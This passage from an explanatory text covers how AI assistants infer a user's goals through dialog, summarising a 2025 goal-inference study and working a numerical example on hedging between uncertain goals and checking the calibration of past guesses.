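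An assistant can also find missing goals through conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates its list of possible goals as the user talks. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" when asked. The system uses a language model to propose goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest, and it can ask about those it is unsure of. It matched users' intentions better than systems without explicit goal tracking in shopping, household and coding tasks. However, those users were mostly simulated, and the same language models that propose the goals also estimate how likely they are. Ma and colleagues note that current assistants often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and fail to recover from them.

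Keeping some weight on every listed goal limits the damage from a wrong guess. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a person wants the kitchen and thinks the other three rooms are equally likely. It can either guarantee access to the kitchen alone or give the person an 80% chance of reaching whichever room they want. With $\zeta = 2$, the weighted sums are 0.9 and 0.64, so it chooses the first option. If it mixes its beliefs with equal weights for all four rooms, it switches to the second option once the equal weights make up more than 40% of the mixture.

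Switching lowers the person's chance of success from 90% to 80% if the assistant's 90% estimate is accurate, but raises it from 70% to 80% if guesses like this one are right only 70% of the time. To tell which is true, the assistant needs a record of how often its past guesses were right. It can't get that record by watching people who settled for the kitchen because its door was the only one open.
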